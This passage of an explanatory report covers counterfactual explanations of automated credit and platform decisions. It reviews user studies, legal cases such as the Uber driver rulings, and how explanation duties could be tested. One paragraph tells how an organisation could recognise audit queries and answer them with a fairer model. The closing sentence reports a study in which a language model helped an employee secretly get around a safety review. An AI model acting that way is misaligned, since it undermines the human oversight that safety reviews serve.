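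What-if access also adds less risk than it seems to. The applicant in the toy example who borrowed 2,800 euros from her brother needed only the counterfactual about debt, which the lender might have sent her anyway. The best protection is to check the information applicants provide. Having applicants test the old version of the model also helps, because what they learn from it becomes less useful once the lender has updated the model.

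An organisation could also cheat by recognising test queries and answering them with a fairer model than the one it uses for real decisions, much as some carmakers programmed engines to run cleaner during emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced audits with unusual inputs, compulsory logs and penalties.

### Who pays?

Running a model on one more input costs almost nothing, but storing old versions, handling requests and helping people understand the answers is expensive. Stewart expects few people to use the right, noting that American consumers file about 8 million credit report disputes a year, equal to 4% of consumers with active credit. At Stewart's figure of 5 to 10 dollars per dispute, these cost 40 to 80 million dollars a year. Credit disputes are a rough guide at best, because correcting an entry is simpler than testing a model.

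Huang and Grote acknowledge that case workers would cost more, and leave open how much extra cost is acceptable. Stewart proposes a cheaper form of help: a standard set of 10 to 15 queries about protected characteristics that would run automatically on request and produce a report in plain language. Publicly funded testing services would handle difficult cases.

Lenders could start with the much simpler check that Huang and Grote suggest for Aisha's mortgage, confirming the recorded values with the applicant and rerunning the model if any are wrong. Only applicants who still suspect another problem, such as discrimination, would then need further queries and a case worker. Those applicants, not the lender, should choose what to test.

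## Do people succeed in using explanations to change decisions?

Experiments on counterfactual explanations mostly measure how well people understand a model, how satisfied they are, or how much they trust it. None of the experiments below gave participants a wrong decision about themselves and checked whether they got it reversed. Court cases and regulators' decisions show how real challenges ended, but only for people who managed to bring one.

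Feeling informed, finding an error and winning a challenge are different things. The applicant with the unrecorded repayment might find a counterfactual about her income clear and helpful, and say so in a survey, without noticing that the repayment is missing. If she did notice, she would still have to persuade the lender to change its decision.

### Do counterfactuals help people understand a model?

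Developers of counterfactual methods seldom test them on people. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 7% of the papers proposing such methods included an evaluation with users. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) cites an older survey in which the figure was 21%.

In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Warren, Keane and Byrne showed 127 participants the decisions of a simple system that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some participants read counterfactual explanations, some read causal explanations ("because he drank this much"), and a control group got none. People who read counterfactuals predicted the system's decisions more accurately than the control group, but no more accurately than people who read causal explanations. They were more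 satisfied with their explanations than the causal group was, and trusted them more. A lender that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction would therefore pick counterfactuals, although its customers would understand the model no better than with causal explanations.

Other experiments have found no objective benefit. According to Röber and colleagues' summary of earlier work, people fairly consistently rate counterfactuals as useful, but results for measured understanding are mixed. In one study they cite, van der Waa and colleagues (2021) tested contrastive explanations of advice on managing diabetes. The explanations did not improve performance on the task, and they seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, which is worse than having no effect for someone who needs to notice a mistake.

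Röber and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals work better with ranges than with single values. For the toy lender, an interval counterfactual might be "with an income of 2,400 to 2,500 euros and a debt of 8,000 to 9,000 euros, you would have got the loan". Every combination within those ranges scores at least 0.61, so the applicant learns that she does not have to match exact figures.

For the experiment, the researchers recruited 236 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them houses from a synthetic dataset based on the Dutch housing market. A model predicted each house's price from ten features. Participants got either no explanation, an importance score for each feature, single-value counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals described how the house would have to differ for the model to predict a price 50,000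 euros lower. The table compares each kind of explanation with no explanation.

| Task | Feature importance | Single-value counterfactual | Interval counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the true price after seeing the model's prediction and the explanation | No significant difference | No significant difference | Smaller errors |
| Estimate the true price and the model's prediction from the features alone | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
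| Choose between the model's estimate and one's own | No significant difference | No significant difference | Chose the model more often |
| Make the same choice with three of the ten features hidden | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Röber and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, so their results don't support their conclusion that intervals are clearly superior. In the first task, the effect of intervals was significant at the usual 5% level, while the effect of single values narrowly missed it (p = 0.079). Intervals probably helped a little compared with no explanation, and single values may have helped too.

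The second task matters most for recourse, because an applicant planning her next step has to work out what the model would decide about a changed profile. Participants had already seen 20 explained predictions, and received the correct answer and an explanation after each new guess. Even so, no group predicted the model's output better than the control group.

The third task measured trust in the model. Choosing the model was often sensible, because participants generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, but a person whom the model has misjudged needs a reason to doubt it if they are to contest the decision. Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, so they could not test whether people with interval counterfactuals would have stopped trusting a bad model. Participants also did not have to choose an action that would change a decision about their own lives.

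### How do judges and lawyers respond?

A person who contests a decision also has to convince whoever reviews it. In *"If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?"* (2022), Yacoby and colleagues asked eight sitting US state court judges to think aloud while deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The judges saw recommendations from a risk assessment tool, along with counterfactuals showing how small changes to the defendant's data would have changed its output.

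The counterfactuals did not change the judges' decisions. At first, the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for real facts about the defendant. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them because they saw their job as deciding about the actual person.

Eight judges are too few to generalise from, and the study did not include a defence lawyer using a counterfactual to attack the score. Telling a judge that a defendant's risk score would be lower if he had one conviction fewer gives the judge little reason to act. The counterfactual becomes an argument about the actual defendant if his file lists one conviction too many, because the correct number would lower his score. The judges' reaction therefore fits the earlier conclusion that a counterfactual must be paired with a proven fact.

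State and colleagues asked legal experts what they thought of current explanation methods. They approached about thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews of about half an hour. For the questionnaire, each expert acted as the internal legal adviser of a bank that had refused credit to customers its model classified as high-risk, and assessed the explanations the bank would send those customers.

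All nine experts saw a chart of the features that mattered most across all customers. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual decision: a chart of each feature's contribution, a table of two counterfactuals from the DiCE method, and a pair of rules, one for the actual decision and one for the opposite. Six experts assessed the DiCE table.

The experts found that the explanations were hard to understand and lacked information. They disagreed about whether the explanations complied with the GDPR, and State and colleagues could not name any method that complied. The experts' views on compliance depended closely on whether the explanation would let the customer exercise her rights. The experts also raised the conflict of interest between a bank that writes the explanation and a customer who may want to use it against the bank.

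Two altered versions of a customer's data cannot explain why the controller considers each category of data relevant or how it builds the profile. The data protection authorities' guidelines recommend telling people both.

Each expert assessed one customer whom the model had correctly classified as high-risk and another whom it had misclassified. Their answers for the two cases differed so little that the researchers merged them. This suggests that an explanation can look much the same to a specialist whether the refusal was right or wrong. It does not prove that the experts would have missed the error, because the study collected their opinions about explanations and did not test whether they could find mistakes. The study also assumed that the bank's explanations were truthful.

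For *Two Means to an End Goal*, a study of public authorities, Schmude and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation. The experts discussed how they would advise someone affected by a system that allocates welfare, and how they would advise the agency. The study distinguishes challenges in court from those made through other channels, and individual challenges from collective ones. Many successful challenges are collective, though most research on counterfactuals assumes a single applicant reading an explanation of her own case.

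### What do 168 legal cases show?

Stewart collected legal disputes about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 and recorded whether the people affected had access to evidence about the system. Full access meant they had their input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases. Partial access could mean seeing only the outputs or a pattern in aggregate data.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open |
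|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Of the 109 resolved cases with access, 101 succeeded, compared with 1 of the 11 without. The one success without access involved a mass lockout from unemployment benefits in California, which the state reversed after public outcry and pressure from legislators. The six failures with full access were all lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

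Stewart also rated how well the organisation had explained its decision. Among people with access to evidence, 34 of 36 succeeded after a detailed explanation and 33 of 35 after no explanation. All four who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence failed. The explanation made no visible difference in these figures, but four cases are very few, and a good explanation might have prompted some people to look for evidence.

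The table does not prove that access helps claimants win, and Stewart does not claim that it does. People without evidence often never sue, and lawyers turn away claims they cannot prove. Claimants who get access and find nothing may drop the case before it counts as a loss. Companies may settle to avoid damaging disclosures. Claimants with strong cases may also be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win.

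An invented example shows how much that last effect could explain. Suppose there are 100 strong claims, which succeed 95% of the time, and 100 weak ones, which succeed 5% of the time, and that access doesn't change either rate. If 90 of the strong claims and 10 of the weak ones have access, 86% of those with access will succeed, compared with 14% of those without. That gap is nearly as wide as Stewart's.

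The open cases add more uncertainty. Of the 28 cases without access, 17 had no outcome yet. If all 17 eventually succeeded and all the open cases with access failed, the success rates would be 64% without access and 72% with it. This is very unlikely, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the 11 finished cases without access.

Stewart coded every case alone. In a second round of coding two weeks later, Stewart gave the same answer on access for 47 of 50 cases and on the outcome for 48. Stewart therefore applied the rules consistently, but another researcher might have applied them differently.

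The coding rule creates a more serious problem. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalises applicants over 50, and no access if they could only say that the system was biased. A specific claim is usually stronger, so the measure of access partly measures the strength of the case.

Three of the losing cases show how uncertain the classification is. In the text, Stewart describes a housing case against Redfin, a case against the retailer Macy's and a case about LinkedIn's salary estimates as failures despite access, but the appendix lists all three as cases without access. Following the appendix would change the success rate among cases without access from 1 in 11 to 1 in 14. The overall pattern would hold, but it is awkward that the claimants lost all three doubtful cases.

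In other cases, people were suing for access itself. Stewart lists CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet as a success with full access, although the dispute was about what the agency had to disclose to her. Access in such a case is a result of success, so the case isn't evidence that access leads to success.

"Success" also covers more than overturning a decision about one person. Stewart counts settlements of at least $50,000, judgments, injunctions and formal findings by regulators. The list includes a settlement over hidden fees at the food delivery company Grubhub and an internal audit after which Amazon abandoned a hiring tool. The 93% success rate therefore does not mean that a rejected applicant who obtains evidence has a 93% chance of getting a new decision.

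The survey gives decent evidence that people who know nothing about how a system treated them seldom win, and that a good explanation did not visibly make up for this. The survey cannot show how many more would win if the law gave them access.

### The drivers' cases in Amsterdam

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola brought some of the best-known cases in Stewart's list. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, ending their income from the app. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters.

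The district court first ruled against them, in March 2021. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a law firm's summary, Uber told the court that its software only flagged possible fraud, that a specialised team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before the company deactivated anyone. The court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, so Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply.

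A month later, in a separate case, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports. The court held that Uber had dismissed them by solely automated means and that the decisions should be nullified. This is the clearest example here of people getting automated decisions reversed. But Uber had not defended the case, so the court gave a default judgment and the drivers did not have to refute the company's account of its human reviewers.

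The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases on 4 April 2023. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* describes one case by four drivers whom Uber had deactivated and two about access to data, one against Uber and one against Ola. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit organisation, brought the appeal in support of members of a British drivers' union. The court overturned the earlier finding about human review and concluded, in a passage quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act".

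The four deactivated drivers had asked Uber for information, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that the court found Uber had wrongly refused the requests of three drivers, while the fourth had not sufficiently shown this. The court ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight at an aggregate level, so that the drivers could challenge their dismissals, according to the union ADCU's statement, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

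In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had disobeyed the order in the case of two drivers. It ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 for each further day (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). Two and a half years after their first defeat, these drivers had won a right to information, a second ruling to enforce it and some money, but they still had to use the information to contest the fraud allegations.

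### The fine of 824,990,000 euros

French drivers complained to a regulator instead. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, submitted a collective complaint to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. The complaint involved 171 drivers, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because of where Uber has its headquarters, and in August 2026 it fined the company 824,990,000 euros for conduct between 2018 and 2022.

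The Dutch authority found that Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decision-making. It says Uber has since stopped the violations.

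Uber has appealed, and no court has ruled on the fine yet. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and it had never automated permanent deactivations. The company also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The authority based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, less than half the legal maximum.

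The same complaint had already led to a fine of 10 million euros in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and another of 290 million euros in 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU. If the fines survive the appeals, regulators will have achieved a lot from one complaint, but the drivers get none of the money. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that had helped them seek data about the decisions, is preparing a class action for compensation.

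Few people could have done this alone. The French drivers had help from a human rights organisation, a data rights group and two regulators, and the fine still came six years after the complaint. In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

### Did a counterfactual help anyone win?

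No counterfactual appears in the regulators' summaries of the Uber fine or in the published accounts of the Amsterdam rulings. The drivers won because nobody had properly reviewed the decisions and because Uber had withheld information. A counterfactual about a driver's data could not have revealed either problem.

A counterfactual explanation might have helped drivers contest the accusations themselves. Uber's systems treated an unnecessary detour to inflate the fare as one sign of fraud. If a driver had read, "without the detour on 3 May, we would not have suspended your account", he would have known which trip to explain. He could then have shown, for example, that the road was closed that day, though the date alone would have helped him almost as much.

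Comparing a real application with an altered one did help in another case on Stewart's list. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that its software rejected older applicants. According to the commission's complaint, a rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview. The Finnish credit case described earlier also depended on such a comparison.

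Neither company volunteered this information. The job applicant ran the test herself, and in Finland it took an ombudsman's investigation to establish the facts. Both cases also concerned discrimination, where a changed result is itself strong evidence. The job applicant could run her test because the tutoring company let her apply twice and did not check her age. Someone refused a loan can rarely do the same, because lenders usually verify applicants' details, and giving false ones may be a crime.

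## Which parts of the legal duty can be written as a testable specification?

A rejected borrower can rarely check an explanation against the lender's model. An auditor with access to the model could, but would need tests that an explanation can pass or fail, and EU law offers few. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) found no general definition of explainability in either EU or French law. Researchers have precisely defined validity, faithfulness and similar properties, but have mostly inferred for themselves that the law requires them.

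### Matching legal words to tests

The table matches legal phrases to properties of an explanation for a fixed classifier. "Stated" means that a legal text, or the CJEU's reading of it, contains the requirement. "Inferred" means that scholars derive it from vaguer wording. "Desirable" means that it would help applicants, but none of the laws discussed here requires it.

| Legal wording | Property | Basis | Test for the toy lender |
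|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure and principles "actually applied" (CJEU) | Faithfulness to the model that made the decision | Stated, without a measure | Run the stored model on the recorded data and get 0.46 |
| Which of her data the lender used (CJEU) | Complete list of inputs | Stated | Compare the notice with the model's inputs |
| A "variation" in her data that changes the result (CJEU) | Validity | Stated, if the lender chooses this form | Run the model with a debt of €9,200 |
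| "Concise" and "intelligible" (GDPR, Article 12) | Few features and few changes | Inferred | Count them |
| The same words | Tested comprehension | Desirable | Ask customers questions about the notice |
| "Clear and meaningful" (AI Act, Article 86) | Stability: similar people get similar explanations | Inferred | Change the data slightly and compare |
| None | Actionability | Desirable | Check the changes against a list of what people can change |
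| None | Plausibility | Desirable | Compare the profile with those of past customers |
| None | Robustness to model updates | Desirable | Run the counterfactual on the new model |

Faithfulness is easy to test for the toy lender but harder for methods that explain a complex model through a simpler approximation. The usual measure is fidelity, which *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) describes as the share of cases in which the approximation predicts the same result as the model. At 95% fidelity, the approximation predicts a different decision from the model's for 5 people in 100. Each of those five is entitled to an explanation of her own decision, so high average fidelity is no defence against her complaint.

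Researchers usually report validity as an average too. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) defines it as the proportion of people whose counterfactual gets the desired decision. In legal notices, every counterfactual needs to be valid, because an invalid one is a false statement to the person who reads it. Lenders can meet this standard because they can check each counterfactual by running the model once.

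Counting features is a poor test of whether people will understand an explanation, because a short one can still mislead. Europe's data protection authorities suggest in their transparency guidelines that controllers who are unsure whether people will understand their notices try user panels or readability tests. People often like explanations that do not improve their understanding, so a panel should be given a task, such as finding a wrong entry in the notice.

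### Should the law require actionable counterfactuals?

Actionability has a simple formal definition. If $\mathcal F_{act}$ is the set of features a person can change, *Fair Recourse for All* calls a counterfactual $x'$ actionable when

$$\mathrm{supp}(x-x')\subseteq\mathcal F_{act}$$

where $\mathrm{supp}$ picks out the features that differ between the person's profile and the counterfactual. An auditor can check this in an instant once somebody has drawn up the list of changeable features, but drawing it up is the hard part. Plausibility is similar. The same paper suggests measuring it with a neural network trained to reconstruct typical profiles, and someone has to decide how large a reconstruction error is acceptable.

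*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that making actionability compulsory may violate "Success", the requirement that a method always produce an explanation. Compulsory actionability would also rule out the counterfactuals that can reveal discrimination. A lawmaker who wants to help people improve their chances could require actionable advice in addition to an explanation, but should not require every explanation to be actionable.

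### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to score how well explanation methods meet the Act's requirements. A lawyer on the team coded each of the Act's explanation duties as a list of properties. Under this coding, an Article 86 explanation must include every feature that influenced the result and no others, be stable and be short. Resistance to deliberate manipulation is a partial requirement. The team rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on each property, divided the ratings by 5, and averaged them within three groups: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Partial requirements counted half as much as full ones. The final score is the average of the three group scores.

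The published ranking for Article 86 lists the top three methods. The last row applies the same formula to the paper's ratings for DiCE, which produces diverse counterfactuals.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (each feature's contribution) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (conditions that fix the decision) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
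| RuleSHAP (if-then rules) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

SHAP assigns each feature a share of the gap between a person's score and the average score. For the toy lender's linear formula, with the features treated as independent, these shares are −0.24 for income, −0.20 for debt and −0.30 for months at the address. These are the shortfalls that a US lender could use to find its principal reasons.

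DiCE ties with RuleSHAP for third place, held back by its stability rating. Sovrano and colleagues gave it 1 out of 5 because its search starts at random and can return different counterfactuals each time. A 2 would raise its score to 0.71 and put it second, and a 4 would tie it with SHAP. A lender can fix the random starting point, though similar applicants might still get different counterfactuals. It is debatable whether this variation is a legal defect, since two different counterfactuals can both be true and Wachter and colleagues wanted people to receive several. The better reason to care about stability is that a lender could rerun an unstable search until it produced a convenient answer.

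Much depends on single ratings, which ChatGPT drafted. The researchers then revised every one by comparing the methods in the literature, without running new experiments. The ranking held when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings, which are less certain than the weights. A method that lacks a property entirely gets a rating of 1, which still earns it 0.2.

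The scores leave out actionability, plausibility and tested comprehension. They measure only how well a method explains a model, not what a credit officer adds to the decision, which Article 86 also covers. Sovrano and colleagues warn that their scores do not prove compliance. The scores are useful for drawing up a shortlist of methods, and because the coding is explicit, a lawyer who disagrees with an entry can change it and see how the result changes.

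### How far can tests go?

Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues covered a wider range of law in *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024). They observed that the debate about law and explainable AI concentrated on the AI Act, so they also examined data protection, product safety and liability, and the duties of company managers. They started from an existing list of 12 properties of explanations, added 5 based on legal practice, and worked out which ones each field needs. They found that the fields need different properties, so a method that suits one may not suit another. For the GDPR, they doubt that counterfactuals alone are enough and would add information about each feature's importance. They also found that current methods do not satisfactorily provide correct explanations or estimates of how confident one can be in them.

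Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues are more sceptical about measurement, holding that legal requirements are inherently qualitative and cannot be evaluated quantitatively. They do link the legal demand for truthfulness to technical properties including fidelity, robustness and equal quality across groups, and the demand for intelligibility to low complexity.

This is true of compliance as a whole, but parts of the duty can be tested. If the toy lender's notice gives a score of 0.46 and the stored model returns 0.52, the notice is wrong whatever the context. Tests can therefore prove that an explanation fails, but not that it is meaningful to the person who receives it.

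*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) extends the checklist from the explanation to the procedure around it. Its questionnaire covers eight properties, such as who can contest a decision, what records the organisation keeps and whether outsiders audit it. Ten yes-or-no items concern practical matters like fee waivers, languages and deadlines, which an auditor can easily verify. The questionnaire has three weaknesses. Organisations fill it in about themselves. It combines the answers into one score, so good record-keeping could make up for a missing appeal route, which the law would not accept. It also measures the quality of explanations by asking users to rate them, and ratings reflect satisfaction more than understanding.

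### Standards and official guidance

A technical standard could settle some of these choices. Fresz and colleagues mention ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international specification on explainability that was still a draft when they wrote. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the Act's technical requirements. This presumption does not cover Article 86, so a deployer could not rely on it to show that it had explained a decision properly.

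Data protection authorities have given more concrete advice in their guidelines on automated decisions. They recommend that a controller tell people which categories of data it uses and why it considers them relevant, how it builds any profile, why the profile matters to the decision, and how it uses the profile in their case. In the guidelines' credit example, which State and colleagues quote, the lender also tells applicants that it regularly tests its scoring methods to keep them "fair, effective and unbiased". An auditor can check that the lender ran such tests, but an individual applicant learns almost nothing from that statement.

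French administrative law comes closer to a specification. When a person asks about an algorithmic decision, the public authority that made it must give her, in intelligible form, the data processed and their sources, the parameters and any weights applied to her case, the operations carried out, and how far the algorithm contributed to the decision. An auditor could check most of these items against the system's records, but the rule does not bind private lenders.

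Software can produce part of such an account automatically. State and colleagues describe an earlier project in which researchers and regulators defined 13 categories of explanation for loan decisions. They built a demonstrator that covers eight of these categories, writing explanations in plain language from the system's audit trail. This works only if the lender records the necessary information from the start. An expert interviewed by Schmude and colleagues complained that technical explanations are often missing because nobody thought of them at the beginning. *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026) approaches the right to an explanation through Article 25 of the GDPR, which obliges controllers to build data protection into their systems.

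### Is a technical explanation a "regulatory fiction"?

Górski thinks better tests would not solve the real problem. A lender can formally comply by handing over feature weights or counterfactuals and still leave the customer with no argument against the decision. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction" and wants the right to an explanation to include a legal justification.

The argument relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to give reasons based on the facts and the law, but nobody expects the judge to disclose which neurons fired during the case. The judge also cannot simply report that an expert witness reached a certain conclusion. Similarly, Górski expects a bank that relies on a credit score to set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and to connect them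 in an argument that the customer or a supervisory authority can examine.

*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) compared explanations for end users with the functions of giving reasons in law, and urged policymakers to reconsider relying on such explanations. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) reported a broad consensus that automated decisions under the GDPR must be justifiable. According to Górski, Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification. The Consumer Credit Directive, however, does not mention a justification.

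Górski is right that some challenges need a justification. The applicant in the toy example could accept that ten months at her address lowered her score and still ask why the lender is allowed to count this. A counterfactual doesn't provide that justification, so the lender has to explain why it considers the feature relevant and lawful. She can then challenge those reasons.

However, a justification without the technical explanation would be worse. Suppose again that the lender recorded a debt of 12,000 euros when she owed 9,000. It could write that the law requires it to assess whether she can repay, and that her debts are too high for her income. This would be well argued, but she might never find out that the figure was wrong. A justification is also meant to persuade, so the lender has an incentive to give the most respectable reason instead of the one that decided the case. Persuasive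 reasons would become very easy to produce if large language models drafted the justifications, as Górski suggests they could, from the case data and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to guard against false statements.

A judge's written reasons are the best available evidence of how the judge decided, because nobody can rerun the judge's thinking with one fact changed. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) recommended holding AI systems to a standard of explanation similar to the one for humans, but the law can reasonably require more for a fixed classifier, since anyone with access can rerun it. Górski still accepts that technical explanations can contribute to a justification. The lender should therefore give both a justification and a technical explanation, so that the applicant can check the lender's reasons against what the model did.

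### A specimen notice

The toy lender could send its applicant the following notice.

> 1. On 1 December 2026 we refused your loan application. Our software made this decision and no employee was involved.
> 2. The software used three facts about you: a monthly income of €2,400 (from your payslips), debts of €12,000 (from a credit agency) and 10 months at your address (from your application).
> 3. A higher income and a longer time at your address raise your score, and debts lower it. Your score was 0.46. We approve loans for scores of 0.60 or more.
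> 4. We would have approved your application with debts of €9,200, or an income of €2,750, or 24 months at your address, if the other two facts had stayed the same.
> 5. We will approve the same loan if you apply again by 1 June 2027 with debts of €9,200 or less, or an income of €2,750 or more. This does not apply if you have moved, if your finances have otherwise become worse, or if we have announced stricter lending rules. You cannot reach 24 months at your address by that date.
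> 6. The law requires us to check that you are likely to repay. Income and debts show what you can afford. We use time at your address because past borrowers who had recently moved missed more payments.
> 7. If a fact in this letter is wrong, you can send us a document with the correct figure. We will recalculate your score free of charge and send you the result within 14 days.
> 8. You can ask an employee to review the decision for any reason and give them further information. The employee can overturn the decision and will answer within 14 days. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

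The first column of the table refers to the numbered paragraphs.

| Paragraph | What an auditor can test | What needs human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automation | Whether the logs show an employee opening the file | Whether an employee's involvement was meaningful |
| 2. Data used | Whether the values match the model's input and the list is complete | Whether the lender may use each fact |
| 3. Score and threshold | Whether the stored model returns 0.46 and others faced the same threshold | Whether the account is clear enough and the threshold reasonable |
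| 4. Counterfactuals | Whether each one reaches 0.60 | Whether these are the ones she needs |
| 5. Period of validity | Whether the lender approved returning applicants who met the terms | Whether someone's finances had become worse |
| 6. Reasons | Whether recent movers did miss more payments | Whether that justifies using the feature, given its effect on migrants |
| 7. Correction | Whether test corrections change the score, and how long replies take | Whether a document is sufficient proof |
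| 8. Review | How many reviews took place, how long they took and how many succeeded | Whether the reviewer considered the applicant's arguments |

The notice contains more than the law clearly requires. None of the laws discussed here requires the lender to make the promise in paragraph 5, and an applicant may have no right to learn the threshold. The toy lender can safely write "or less" and "or more" because its formula is linear and each extra month at the same address only helps the applicant. A lender with a complex model would have to test the whole range before making such a promise. As shown earlier, the three counterfactuals also reveal the toy lender's whole decision rule.

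A wrong debt figure from the credit agency would pass every test in the table. If the agency reported 12,000 euros and the applicant owes 9,000, the notice still matches the file, the model returns 0.46 and all three counterfactuals are valid. The auditor has no reason to doubt the figure, and only the applicant is likely to notice the mistake when she reads paragraph 2.

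## Can a decision by a general-purpose model be explained by counterfactuals?

The toy lender can write its notice because its classifier takes three numbers and always returns the same score for them. If the lender replaced it with a general-purpose model, such as a large language model that reads the whole application and follows written instructions on whom to approve, counterfactuals could still explain a refusal. But the lender would have to run the model many times on altered applications to find them, and they would describe how likely approval would have been with each change. The lender could also ask the model what would have changed its decision, which takes fewer runs, but the answers are often wrong.

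### Four ways to use the model

What counts as the input depends on what the lender uses the model for.

| What the model does | The input | What the applicant can change |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts features, which a fixed formula then scores | Documents for the model, extracted numbers for the formula | Her circumstances and the documents that prove them |
| Recommends a decision to an employee | The file and the lender's instructions for the model; the recommendation and the file for the employee | Her file, and what she tells the employee |
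| Decides from documents and instructions | All the text it receives, including the instructions | Her own documents, but not the instructions |
| Acts as an agent that gathers its own evidence | The application, the instructions and whatever the agent finds | The application, and some sources, such as a wrong entry in a register |

Using the model to extract data causes the least trouble, because the methods for fixed classifiers still work on the extracted numbers, even when some are wrong. If the model misreads a bank statement and records a debt of 12,000 euros instead of 9,000, the applicant can spot the mistake as long as the lender shows her the numbers. When the model only makes a recommendation to an employee, the lender can test how different inputs would have changed the recommendation, but not what the employee would have done with a different one.

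Agents' decisions are the hardest to explain by counterfactuals. An agent might look up an applicant's employer, find a report of layoffs and then search for her job title. If she had named another employer, the agent would have run other searches, so nobody can change that one fact and hold the rest of the evidence constant. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) argues that methods that work on single tokens (the words or word fragments a model produces) are inadequate for agents. Suppose an agent chose the cautious option, which was number 2 on its list. In an altered situation, option 2 may be reckless, but a token-level method would still make the agent more likely to answer "2".

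In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) propose giving the user a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a guaranteed high probability. They tested this on an agent that controls a wireless network. For a loan applicant, such a set might contain both approval and refusal, which would be accurate but of little use to her. A lender can learn more by saving everything its agent found and having the model decide again with one fact changed. This tests how the model weighed the evidence, but not what else it would have looked for had that fact been different.

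The rest of this section is mostly about models that decide from documents and instructions.

### What breaks when the input is text

A search for counterfactuals can vary each input feature of a fixed classifier in turn. When a general-purpose model reads an application written in ordinary language, there is no fixed list of features to vary. The model may respond to the applicant's debt, the tone of her cover letter or the order of her documents, and nobody can list all the possibilities in advance.

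There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts. Deleting one word from "I have never missed a payment" reverses its meaning, while replacing four words to get "I have always paid on time" preserves it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures closeness both by how much of the text stays the same and by similarity of meaning. The nearest counterfactual can differ between the two measures.

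Small differences in wording can also change the result. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) traced thousands of unexpected answers to their causes by editing prompts. In one case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review, and the researchers traced this to a system instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

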